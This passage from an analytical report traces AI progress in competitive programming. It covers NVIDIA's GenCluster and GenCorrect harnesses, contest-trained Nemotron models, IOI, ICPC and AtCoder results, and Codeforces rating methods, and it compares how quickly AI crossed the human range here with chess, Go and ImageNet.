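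4. Submit programs from the top-ranked clusters, usually with the hardest subtask first, up to 50 per problem.

Most of this resembles o1-ioi's harness, but the tournament is new. To see how much it helped, Samadi and colleagues tried other ways of choosing submissions from the same programs.

| Method of choosing | Score on IOI 2025 |
|---|---|
| Longest chains of thought | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters | 299.87 |
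| Random | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs agree most with those of all programs | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with a random program from each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, with the longest chain of thought from each cluster | 446.75 |

Choosing the largest clusters had worked best for AlphaCode, but here it did no better than chance, probably because correct programs are rare on problems this hard. If 50 of 5,000 programs are correct, they form a cluster of 50, while a tempting wrong idea might produce a cluster of 1,000. Choosing by size would then favour the wrong cluster, but reading the programs can reveal that the smaller one is better.

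Selecting the programs with the longest chains of thought did worse than random choice with gpt-oss-120b. This is surprising because OpenAI had selected o3's submissions by the amount of computation behind them, and DeepSeek also preferred Speciale's longest chains. A long chain may reflect careful checking or a failure to make progress. Length was useful only for choosing among programs that behaved alike, where it raised the score from 406 to 447. Since the rule can lower scores, o3's high score probably came more from the programs it wrote than from how OpenAI chose among them, although the rule may affect the two models differently.

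GenCluster's score also depended on the number of programs it generated. It averaged 332 points with 50 programs per subtask and scored 447 with 5,000. The higher score was just above the gold threshold of 438.3 and came from a single run, so the medal could be partly luck.

Selection was still imperfect. For 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program was in one of the 50 top-ranked clusters, but a problem's subtasks share its 50 submissions, which leaves fewer than eight per subtask on average. Even so, selection earned about 147 points more than random choice would have, so this general model still benefited substantially from a specialised harness.

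### Training two models for contests

In September 2026 Ficek and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, specialised both the model and the harness and measured the effect of each stage. They started with two of the company's general models. Nemotron-3-Nano has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token, so it takes little compute to run. Nemotron-3-Ultra has 550 billion and uses 55 billion per token. The contest versions are Nano-CC and Ultra-CC.

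The team collected 22,000 problems from 16 families of competitions over two decades and from online contest sites. Software packaged each problem with its tests, time limits and known solutions. The team then removed problems whose tests rejected a correct solution or gave inconsistent verdicts, as well as every problem from the contests they planned to use for evaluation.

The next stage was fine-tuning on another model's reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model, wrote 1.2 million solutions with full chains of thought, averaging about 55 per problem, with more for harder problems. Some were attempts to improve an earlier solution, which the harness would later require. Nano trained on all of these examples three times, while Ultra trained once on a smaller set of about 478,000.

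Finally, the team trained Nano with reinforcement learning on 2,847 problems. Nano made 16 attempts at each problem and got a reward only for a program that earned full marks. The team kept the version from step 39, after about 40,000 attempts, compared with about 5.3 million for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning for Ultra would have cost too much.

The table shows average scores on IOI 2025. The last two rows use GenCorrect, the team's harness.

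| Stage | Nano | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one program per problem | 130 | 273 |
| After fine-tuning | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | – |
| After one GenCorrect round | 361 | 344 |
| After five GenCorrect rounds | 468 | 502 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled Nano's score but added only 31 points to Ultra's, probably because Ultra was already much stronger. Contest training brought the small model roughly to the level the large one had reached without it. Reinforcement learning added only 11 points. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a single reward at the end of a very long chain of thought gives the model little information about which steps were good. The run was also very short.

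More attempts could not make up for the lack of fine-tuning. The original Nano would score 272 if it could submit 200 programs per problem, while the fine-tuned version scores 280 with one.

General models from other companies outscored both contest models when each wrote one program per problem. GLM-5.2 scored 396, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 341 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 332. Contamination could explain some of this lead, because the 2025 problems were public before the general models came out. On *LiveCodeBench Pro*, both contest models slightly outscored DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model whose reasoning they had copied. Still, contest training mostly helped weaker models catch up with stronger general ones.

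### GenCorrect: learning from the judge

GenCluster uses the judge's scores only to decide when a subtask is finished. GenCorrect also uses them to write better programs, as a human contestant would. It works in five rounds, each with up to 200 new programs and 10 submissions per problem.

After discarding programs that do not compile, the harness chooses ten that differ from one another. It starts with the program that ranks highest on simple signs of quality, such as being complete. It then repeatedly adds the program that is least like those already chosen. If *C* is the set chosen so far and sim(*c*, *z*) is the similarity between two programs' code, the next choice is the program *c* with the largest value of

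min over *z* in *C* of (1 − sim(*c*, *z*))

Suppose the harness has chosen two programs. One candidate has similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to them, so its smallest distance (1 minus similarity) is 0.1. A second has similarities of 0.5 and 0.6, so its smallest distance is 0.4. The harness picks the second because the first is nearly a copy of a program already chosen. Once it has chosen ten programs, it groups each remaining program with the most similar of the ten and submits the highest-ranked program from each group.

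The judge returns a score for each subtask. For subtask *t*, the harness records the best score after round *r*:

A_r(t) = max(A_(r−1)(t), best score on *t* in round *r*)

Suppose a problem has subtasks worth 20, 30 and 50 points. In the first round, one program earns 20, 10 and 0, and another earns 0, 30 and 0. The record of the best score on each subtask is then 20, 30 and 0, so only the last subtask is unfinished. In the next round, the model receives this record and several of the earlier programs, with instructions to choose one unfinished subtask, preferably the one with the most points left. It may use or ignore the earlier programs.

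Ultra-CC scored lower than Nano-CC after the first round but made better use of the feedback. It passed the gold threshold after three rounds, one round sooner than Nano-CC. Its final score almost equals the 505 points it would have earned by submitting 200 independently written programs per problem, four times the number allowed.

Feedback helped less on the ICPC problems, where both models soon stopped improving. An ICPC verdict covers only whether the whole program passed, so the model gets no information about which part of its idea works.

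GenCorrect produced at most 6,000 programs for the six problems, while GenCluster produced 195,000. The comparison is not entirely fair because gpt-oss-120b was a weaker model, scoring only about 244 points with one program per problem in NVIDIA's tests. But sampling, selection and feedback together added a similar number of points for all three models: about 203 for gpt-oss-120b, 198 for Ultra-CC and 177 for Nano-CC. Both contest models gained more from these methods than from contest training.

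Ficek and colleagues report GenCorrect scores only for the models they had trained for contests. Running GLM-5.2 in the same harness would show whether the contest training was necessary. Since GLM-5.2 wrote better programs on the first try, it might well have scored higher.

### The 2026 olympiad

Ficek and colleagues tested their system on the IOI 2025 problems after these were public, and used the results to decide how to prepare for the next olympiad. The 2026 event in Tashkent was a cleaner test because they ran the system during the contest, before the problems became public, with the same time limits, submission limits and ban on internet access as the students.

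They made three main changes for the event:

- They fine-tuned Ultra on reasoning by GLM-5.2 instead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which raised its IOI 2025 score with one program per problem from 304 to 356.
- They stored the model's numbers less precisely, which lowered that score to 317 but made it generate text 3.7 times as fast.
- They had it write 1,000 programs per problem in the last round and chose ten by running them on generated tests, much as GenCluster does.

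With the second change, the team accepted worse individual programs to get more of them before the deadline, which can make sense when a system has many attempts.

NVIDIA's system scored 535.4 points. The best of nearly 400 students scored 498.27, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The NVIDIA entry was unofficial, and the olympiad did not supervise it.

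After the contest, the team ran the standard GenCorrect method on the same problems five more times. Its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, with an average of 521.72. The average run would have beaten the best student by about 23 points, but the worst would have finished about three points behind. The live score was 14 points above the average and within the range, so the special preparations may have added little.

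The system used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips. Answers averaged about 84,000 tokens, so writing all the programs would have taken roughly 0.9 billion tokens, an eighth of what GenCluster used for the same step. The chips probably mattered more for speed than for volume, because the system had to finish each round before starting the next and fit all five rounds into a five-hour session. Ficek and colleagues describe the result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources.

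The margin over the best student also depends on the year. The 2025 winner scored 591.23, so 535.4 points would have fallen about 56 points short of first place that year. The 2026 problems were apparently harder for the students but not for NVIDIA's system.

This run is the best recent evidence that specialisation still works, but it is weaker evidence that specialisation is better than general training, because the system learned its reasoning by copying a general model. By November 2026, two general models had perfect scores on Vals AI's olympiad benchmark, although models may have seen older problems in training.

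### How much harness does a strong model need?

The systems that reached gold-medal level on the IOI 2025 problems used very different harnesses. OpenAI's system competed during the olympiad, and the others worked on the problems afterward.

| System | Training | Choice of submissions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 entry | General | Another model and a simple rule | 533.29 |
| Ultra-CC | Contest fine-tuning | GenCorrect | 502.0 |
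| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Reasoning in several areas | Basic filters, then longest chains of thought | 492 |
| Nano-CC | Contest fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | GenCorrect | 468.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | GenCluster | 446.75 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | General, with many contest problems | Up to 50 rounds of 40 programs | 439.28 |

Speciale came within ten points of Ultra-CC with a much simpler harness. It generated 500 programs per problem and had no tools for running them. DeepSeek discarded programs that failed the example tests and overlong answers, and used another model to remove attempts that contained an admission of failure. It then submitted the 50 programs with the longest chains of thought. DeepSeek did not cluster the programs or run a tournament, and it did not use the judge's scores to guide new attempts.

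A strong model can therefore do without the most elaborate parts of a harness. This agrees with the results for o3, which had learned to test its own programs.

However, every system in the table still generated many programs and chose among them. So did OpenAI's entry in the 2025 ICPC finals, which had no bespoke harness, according to the company's statement quoted by Willison. The stated purpose of the small harness for AtCoder in 2026 was to let the model use more computation. Even a small harness can use a lot of computation, because a few lines of code are enough to request ten thousand programs.

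OpenAI's AtCoder system still used a harness, although The Decoder had reported Noam Brown's prediction that a model might do better without one by then. A fair test would compare the same model with and without a harness, using equal computation. OpenAI has not published such a comparison, so it is unclear how much the harness contributed to the win.

The evidence so far suggests that general training replaced most hand-written rules for selecting programs, but that systems still use a lot of computation on each problem. This practice is no longer specific to contests. DeepSeek let Speciale revise its mathematical proofs repeatedly until they passed its own checks, and the AtCoder team's approach of scaling up computation would suit any task that allows many attempts.

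### The same model on other work

OpenAI has the strongest evidence for generality in the sense of one model doing many tasks. The best model in its 2025 IOI entry had also reached gold-medal level in mathematics, and GPT-5, which solved most of the ICPC problems, was already a public product. AlphaCode could not handle a comparable range of tasks because its developers had trained it only to write programs.

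OpenAI's reasoning models improved at ordinary software work as well as contests. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* includes results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that a model must fix. An early version of o1, called o1-preview, scored about 8 percentage points higher than GPT-4o. The full o1 gained almost 9 more points, and o3 another 23. These gains don't prove that contest practice made the models better at fixing bugs, because their general training may have included similar software tasks.

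Results from open models show that a model can be strong in one of the two skills without being equally strong in the other. Yang and colleagues compared Nemotron-Cascade 2 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general model of similar size from Alibaba.

| Test | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 | 439.28 points | 348.6 points |
| *LiveCodeBench Pro*, medium problems | 27.6% | 17.8% |
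| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 76.1% | 84.2% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 50.2% | 69.2% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 21.1% | 40.5% |
| Customer service with software tools (τ²-Bench) | 58.9% | 81.2% |

NVIDIA's model was clearly better at contest programming but clearly worse at everything else in the table. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to weaker general knowledge and too little training on tasks that require many steps with tools. Gaining contest skill probably did not make the model worse at other tasks. Nemotron-3-Nano, which NVIDIA built from the same pre-trained model, scored even lower on all five non-contest tests for which it has results, including 38.8% on software bugs.

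DeepSeek found a similar limit to transfer. Reinforcement learning on invented everyday tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget, made V3.2 much better at unfamiliar tasks with software tools, but reinforcement learning only on code and web search did not. A general model therefore seems to need training on many kinds of task, including contest programming.

Speciale, though good enough for a gold medal, was an experimental variant. DeepSeek offered its customers a weaker main model, V3.2, which it had trained to give shorter answers that cost less. V3.2 had a Codeforces rating of 2386, compared with Speciale's 2701. Speciale used about 77,000 tokens per Codeforces problem and V3.2 about 42,000, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached a rating of 2708 with only 22,000.

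Saving compute is also the main remaining reason to specialise. Nano-CC uses 3 billion parameters for each token, about a twelfth of Speciale's 37 billion, and still reached the gold threshold with GenCorrect. A developer with limited hardware may be able to reach that threshold only by training a small model on a large one's reasoning.

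## How fast was the human range crossed?

AlphaCode reached roughly the middle of the field in simulated Codeforces contests in February 2022. About 34 months later, in December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, which it rated above 99.8% of active competitors. About 19 months after that, in July 2026, an OpenAI system beat every human finalist at AtCoder. AI therefore went from the median contest entrant to above the best human competitors in just under four and a half years.

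The table lists the main results. "Simulated" means the developer ran its system on past contests, and "tries" are the submissions allowed per problem.

| Date | System | Result | Compared with | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | AlphaCode | Top 54.3% on average, rating about 1238 | Entrants in 10 Codeforces rounds | Simulated, 10 tries |
| December 2023 | AlphaCode 2 | 85th percentile, rating about 1630 | Entrants in 12 Codeforces rounds | Simulated, 10 tries |
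| September 2024 | o1-ioi | 49th percentile | IOI contestants | Live, 50 tries |
| September 2024 | o1 | Rating 1673, 89th percentile | Active Codeforces users | Simulated, 10 tries |
| December 2024 | o3 | Rating 2724, 99.8th percentile | Active Codeforces users | Simulated, 10 tries |
| July 2025 | OpenAI model | 2nd | AtCoder heuristic finalists | Live, 10 hours |
| August 2025 | OpenAI system | 6th | 330 IOI contestants | Live, online, unsupervised |
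| September 2025 | OpenAI system | 1st | 139 ICPC teams | Live, 5 hours |
| December 2025 | ALE-Agent | 1st | 804 people in an AtCoder heuristic contest | Live, 4 hours |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Rating 3455 | Codeforces ratings | Simulated, 1 try |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Rating 3206 | Codeforces ratings | Simulated, 10 tries |
| July 2026 | OpenAI system | 1st in both divisions | AtCoder finalists | Live |

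AlphaCode 2's rating is the Codeforces user Chilli's estimate, and o3's comes from a paper that OpenAI published two months after the announcement.

The 34-month figure compares AlphaCode with contest entrants but o3 with active users. Li and colleagues estimated that AlphaCode was at about the 72nd percentile of active users, so AI started well above the middle of that group.

### Codeforces ratings since o3

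Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports a rating of 3455, the highest in the table, for an upgraded reasoning mode of Gemini 3. That rating would fall between sixth and tenth place on the human leaderboard from around May 2026. By the Elo formula, the system would finish ahead of the leader, rated 3792, about 13% of the time.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), the company computed the rating itself from 222 problems in contests between April and October 2025. It used only problems rated above 1500 and gave the system one attempt at each. That is stricter than the ten attempts OpenAI allowed o3, though a reasoning mode can do a lot of computation within one attempt. The document does not explain how Google DeepMind turned the solved problems into a rating. The problems had also been public for months, so some solutions may have been in the training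 data.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes its test in more detail. DeepSeek used 114 problems from 14 Division 1 contests held between May and November 2025. The model wrote 32 programs for each problem, and the testers submitted ten, chosen at random, in random order. Each solved problem earned the median score of the people who solved it after the same number of failed tries.

The best version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with its longest reasoning, earned a rating of 3206, which DeepSeek says would rank 23rd among people. The company measured GPT-5.4 at 3168 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3052.

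This method gives the model a typical human solving time, so the model gets no bonus for answering in minutes. It also doesn't use a learned scoring function to choose submissions, as was done for o3. The 3206 rating is therefore a stricter measure than one that rewards speed or selection. But DeepSeek judged the programs with its own experts' tests instead of the official ones, and the problems had been public for months. If ratings vary between contests as much as *CodeElo* found, an average over 14 contests is uncertain by 80 to 134 points, so the 38-point lead over GPT-5.4 means little.

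The amount of reasoning made a larger difference, so a developer can publish a much higher rating without a new model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rating rose 287 points, from 2919 to 3206, when its context limit was raised from 128,000 to 384,000 tokens and it used a setting that encouraged longer reasoning. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 236 points from the same change.

The choice of test matters at least as much. In the *Solvita* tests, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both rated roughly 2700 to 2850, more than 300 points below DeepSeek's figures for the same two models. Gemini 3 Deep Think's rating is 731 points higher than o3's from 14 months earlier, a gain of about 52 points per month. At that pace, the gap between the two sets of ratings equals about six months of progress.

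In July 2026, NetEase's *竞赛编程Agent进入全球前十！南大、清华新模型CF rating超3500* (2026) reported that a contest agent from Nanjing University and Tsinghua University had passed a Codeforces rating of 3500 and entered the world's top ten. That ranking places the agent among the best human competitors but not ahead of them all. The evidence that AI has passed the best human competitors comes from live contests.

### Other start and end points

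The 53 months depend on which events count as the start and the end.

| Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Contests used to test AlphaCode, December 2021 | AtCoder algorithmic final, July 2026 | 55 |
| AlphaCode's announcement, February 2022 | AtCoder algorithmic final, July 2026 | 53 |
| AlphaCode's journal publication, December 2022 | AtCoder algorithmic final, July 2026 | 43 |
| AlphaCode's announcement, February 2022 | ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | 43 |
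| AlphaCode's announcement, February 2022 | ALE-Agent's win, December 2025 | 46 |
| o1-ioi at the IOI, September 2024 | NVIDIA's system at the IOI, August 2026 | 23 |

AlphaCode's paper appeared in *Science* ten months after the system was announced (DeepMind, 2022). Measuring from the journal date would make the crossing look faster, even though the system had not changed. The announcement is the better starting date, though the month of the test contests is also defensible.

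Measuring from a true beginner's level would add at most seven months to the crossing time. OpenAI's Codex solved almost no competition problems in July 2021, and AlphaCode was already better than most active users seven months later, so AI must have passed the beginner's level in between.

The end point is harder to choose. OpenAI's system solved more problems than any team at the ICPC finals in September 2025, but the teams are made up of university students, and many of the best competitors are no longer eligible. ALE-Agent won a contest three months later, but its results across all its contests ranked it only 66th among active users. The AtCoder algorithmic final had the strongest human field of the three.

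Another possible endpoint is when the public could use a system this good. The AtCoder winner was an unreleased model inside a small harness. In November 2026, two released models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each returned a program for E2, the Codeforces problem that only one contestant had solved. According to 网易, that contestant was rated 3659 before the round, and the second- and third-place finishers both tried the problem and failed. By this measure, the crossing would have taken about 57 months, but the evidence is only one problem, and the testers never submitted the programs to Codeforces.

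The IOI offers the most consistent comparison, because the contest and its scoring stayed nearly the same. OpenAI's system placed in the 49th percentile in 2024 and sixth in 2025, and NVIDIA's system outscored every student in 2026. Ficek and colleagues believe their NVIDIA system was the first AI to beat the top human score on any IOI problem set. In 23 months, AI went from near the median contestant to above the best one.

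The 23-month span is much shorter than the 53-month one because the median IOI contestant is far better than the median Codeforces entrant. In OpenAI's simulations, o1-ioi had a Codeforces rating of 2214, better than 98% of active users, but it placed in the middle of the IOI field. The 23 months therefore cover only the upper part of the human range. The systems also came from two companies.

### Before and after reasoning models

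Systems that sampled and filtered programs raised the best rating from about 1238 (AlphaCode, February 2022) to 1630 (AlphaCode 2, December 2023), or 18 points per month. In the following year, reasoning models raised it to 2724, or 91 points per month.

Progress was probably faster in the second period, but how much faster is uncertain. Google DeepMind placed AlphaCode 2 at a rating closer to 1900. With that figure, the pace was 30 points per month in the first period and 69 in the second, so the ratio falls from about five to a little over two. Comparing the best ratings also leaves out some of the earlier progress, such as AlphaCode 2's 10,000-fold reduction in samples.

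OpenAI's general models improved far faster. The company released GPT-4o in May 2024 and announced o3 seven months later. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives their Codeforces ratings as 808 and 2724, a gain of about 274 points per month, or 15 times the pace from AlphaCode to AlphaCode 2.

Much of that difference comes from the starting point. GPT-4o had no harness for generating and filtering many programs, and although it came out 27 months after AlphaCode, its rating was 430 points lower. General models first had to catch up with specialised systems, and o1's rating of 1673 only brought it level with AlphaCode 2.

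The steep line also spans a single change of method, the introduction of reasoning. A company can make that change only once, so the gain is weak evidence of the pace to expect afterward. Part of o3's rating came from a harness, in which a learned scoring function chose the submissions. The line would have been less steep with one random sample per problem.

These lines predict poorly when extended. The line through AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 reaches 3792, the best human rating in May 2026, in January 2034, or in early 2029 if AlphaCode 2's rating was 1900. The line through GPT-4o and o3 reaches it in April 2025. In fact, an AI system first beat a field of the world's best algorithmic competitors in July 2026.

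Fitting a curve to all the published ratings would be no more reliable. In December 2025 DeepSeek measured Gemini 3 Pro at 2708, slightly below the 2724 that OpenAI had reported for o3 a year earlier. Over that year AI systems went from below a bronze medal to sixth place at the IOI, but the two ratings don't reflect this progress because the tests used different problems and different ways of choosing programs. With about half a dozen ratings and almost as many methods, the shape of a fitted curve would depend largely on which tests it included.

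### Percentiles and ratings

Between AlphaCode and o3, AI gained about 28 percentile points among active users, leaving only 0.2 to gain. A chart of percentiles would therefore show progress almost stopping in December 2024. However, o3's rating was 1,486 points above AlphaCode's and still 1,068 points below the top human's.

The same problem arises with any score that has a maximum. Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, claimed that progress in image recognition was slowing, then withdrew the claim. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as accuracy approaches that limit. Measured by the logarithm of the error rate, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly steady, apart from a jump in 2012.

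The equivalent for contests is to count how many times the number of people ahead of the AI system halves. The share of active users ahead fell from about 28% for AlphaCode to 0.2% for o3, a factor of 140, or about seven halvings in 34 months. OpenAI estimated that o3 was among the top 200 active competitors. Going from 200th place to first takes between seven and eight more halvings, and AI did it in 19 months.

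| Measure | AlphaCode to o3 (34 months) | o3 to the AtCoder win (19 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile among active users | 0.8 points per month | 0.01 points per month |
| Codeforces rating | 44 points per month | 56 points per month |
| Number of people ahead | Halved every 5 months | Halved every 2.5 months |

The second column assumes that the AtCoder winner was as good as the best-rated person on Codeforces, which nobody has measured directly. Even so, progress over the same events appears to nearly stop, speed up slightly or double in speed, depending on the scale.

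Percentiles show how many people an AI system can outperform, but they are useless for tracking progress among the top few hundred people, who all fall within a fraction of one percentile. Ratings are better for that, because a 400-point difference always means the same odds of finishing ahead. However, ratings do not measure effort, and moving from 2800 to 3200 may take a person many more years than moving from 1200 to 1600.

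### Chess, Go and image recognition

The research group AI Impacts has measured how long AI took to cross the human range in several other fields.

| Field | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best player, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional level | About 20 years |
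| Recognising images in ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |
| Competitive programming | Median contest entrant, 2022 | Above 12 of the best competitors, 2026 | About 4.4 years |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing from 1957, when a program had an estimated rating of 800, a beginner's level, to 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and the top human, Garry Kasparov, was rated 2851. It does not use Deep Blue's 1997 match win over Kasparov as the end point, because winning one match does not prove that the computer was better overall.

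By that standard, the crossing in competitive programming has no end date yet. No AI system has a published Codeforces rating clearly above the best human's, and the site bars AI systems from rated rounds. The AtCoder final was a single event, which makes it more like Deep Blue's match than Rybka's rating. If a single event were enough to mark the end, the chess crossing would end in 1997 and shorten to 40 years.

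The starting points also differ, since AlphaCode began at the level of a median contest entrant, while the first chess program in the comparison was a beginner. AI Impacts cites 1500 as the rating of an average chess player. If chess programs had improved evenly from 1957 to 2006, by about 43 points per year, they would have reached 1500 around 1973. From then to 1997 is 24 years, more than five times the four and a half years that programming took. The real improvement was surely less even, and AI Impacts warns that it could not find transparent sources for the early ratings, but no plausible correction would bring the chess figure close to the programming one.

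Deciding when AI finished crossing the human range also required judgement in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match in May 2017. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, points out that the match did not prove AlphaGo was the better player. But a version from October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. By Grace's reasoning, if the May version could have beaten Ke Jie more than 11% of the time, the October version would have beaten him more than half the time. OpenAI has not published a comparable test of a later system against the one that won at AtCoder.

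The figure for StarCraft, a strategy video game, comes from AI Impacts (2020) and covers progress only up to high professional level, below the very best players.

ImageNet is the only field in the table where AI crossed the human range faster than in competitive programming. The task is to name the category of an object in a photograph, with five guesses allowed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that computers took over 14 years to match an untrained person, and only three more to match a trained one. A short crossing can thus follow a long period in which AI performs below everyone. A short crossing can also mean that people don't differ much in skill. An untrained person already recognises most objects in photographs, whereas most people can't solve any contest problems.

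These studies probably make crossings look faster than they usually are. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent research project, began with a question from AI Impacts about skills in which machines had already surpassed people. That excludes any skill where AI entered the human range decades ago but still hasn't achieved mastery, because it has no crossing time yet. The project also largely gave up measuring crossing times, partly because some developers had tested their programs only against experts. Competitive programming avoids this testing problem, since a single Codeforces round can include thousands of people from nearly the whole human range.

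### What people expected

DeepMind described AlphaCode as "far from winning competitions" in February 2022. In December 2023, Google DeepMind wrote that "a lot more remains to be done" before AI could reliably match the best human coders. OpenAI announced o3 one year after that second report, and an OpenAI system won at AtCoder 31 months after it. Neither remark gave a date or a probability, so these results don't show that either was wrong, but neither would have led a reader to expect them so soon.

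AtCoder made a clearer prediction in November 2024, when it exempted its Grand Contests from its AI restrictions because it planned to set only problems that AI could not solve. It ended the exemption 11 months later. In July 2026, OpenAI's system beat the 12 people who had qualified for the final through those contests.

The Decoder reports that Borys Minaiev of OpenAI had expected the system to solve every problem in the final. He also said that OpenAI could not have solved most of them six months earlier. Even someone with an accurate view of the models in January 2026 would therefore have had little reason to expect the July result.

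After the final, Understanding AI predicted that people had probably had their last realistic chance to win a programming contest against top AI models. The IOI a month later was only narrowly consistent with this prediction, because the worst of NVIDIA's later runs on the same problems scored slightly below the best student.

### Why programming contests went quickly

Contest programs are easy to check. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* calls the problems "objectively gradable", which makes them useful for measuring and training models. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at problems during a training run of about eight days, and software graded them. At ten minutes per attempt, a person would have needed more than 400 years of full-time work to do the same grading.

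Developers also had tens of thousands of problems with tests from contest sites, and many millions of solutions that people had submitted. Each problem fits on a page or two, includes everything the solver needs to know, and usually has a solution of at most a few hundred lines. A model can therefore make a complete attempt in minutes, and a developer can run thousands of attempts at once.

The contests also suited AI companies because thousands of rated competitors provide a ready-made scale, and beating them makes news. Some of AI's rapid progress may be due to the money and effort companies put into this kind of problem, rather than how easy it was.

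Programming probably crossed the human range faster than chess mainly because it did so later. Early chess programs ran on the computers of the 1950s and had to rely on rules written by people. By 2022, AI developers had vastly more computing power, a general method of learning from text, and most of the world's public code to train on. Automatic checking doesn't explain the difference, because a chess program can also determine who won without human help, play unlimited practice games, and finish each one quickly, yet chess took decades to cross the range. Automatic checking better explains why contest programming went faster than other kinds of work in the 2020s.

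### Does the speed carry over to other work?

The best reason to expect similar speed elsewhere is that much of the progress in competitive programming came from general models. The same training that raised the Codeforces ratings of OpenAI's models also made them better at mathematics and at fixing real software bugs. Models have also done well on other tasks with reliable automatic checks. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a score of 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam, a difficult mathematics contest for university students, with proofs that a computer verified step by step.

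Developers are also trying to extend the method to tasks that software cannot check directly. To train DeepSeek-V4 on such tasks, DeepSeek used a language model to judge answers against written criteria, and it trained the judge with reinforcement learning too. If such judges become reliable enough, the conditions that allowed fast progress in contest programming could extend to much other work.

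A large jump in contest rating can accompany a small gain on work that looks more like a programmer's job. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* also tested OpenAI's models on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 programming projects that each involve several files and come without example tests. From o1-preview to o1, the Codeforces rating rose by 415 points, but the share of Astra projects solved in one try rose by only 3 percentage points, to 63.9%. The two scales have no common unit, so this does not prove that contest skill transfers weakly.

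DeepSeek's own comparison with GPT-5.4 supports the same conclusion. The two models scored almost the same on Codeforces, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lower on each of these other tests.

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces rating | 3206 | 3168 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 67.9% | 75.1% |
| Fixing bugs in large software projects (SWE-Pro) | 55.4% | 57.7% |
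| Professional work (GDPval-AA rating) | 1554 | 1674 |

If the last rating works like the Elo ratings in chess, DeepSeek's model would produce the better work about a third of the time. On 30 tasks from the company's engineering work, it succeeded 67% of the time. That is useful, but well below what 23rd place among the world's competitive programmers might suggest. When DeepSeek asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether the model was ready to be their main coding model, 52% said yes and 39% leaned toward yes.

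In ordinary programming work, unlike in contests, the customer may not know exactly what the program should do, tests may not exist, and a poor design decision may cause trouble only months later. An Understanding AI article argued that people had lost their last realistic chance in contests, but that human programmers were not obsolete, "at least not yet". Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply outside competitive programming.

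The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much work can be checked easily and reliably. Where such checks exist, the 53 months are a reasonable warning that AI can go from ordinary to superhuman performance within a few years, and that progress need not slow at the level of the best people. If feedback is slow or depends on judgement, the crossing could take much longer, and a contest rating is poor evidence of AI's progress on such work.
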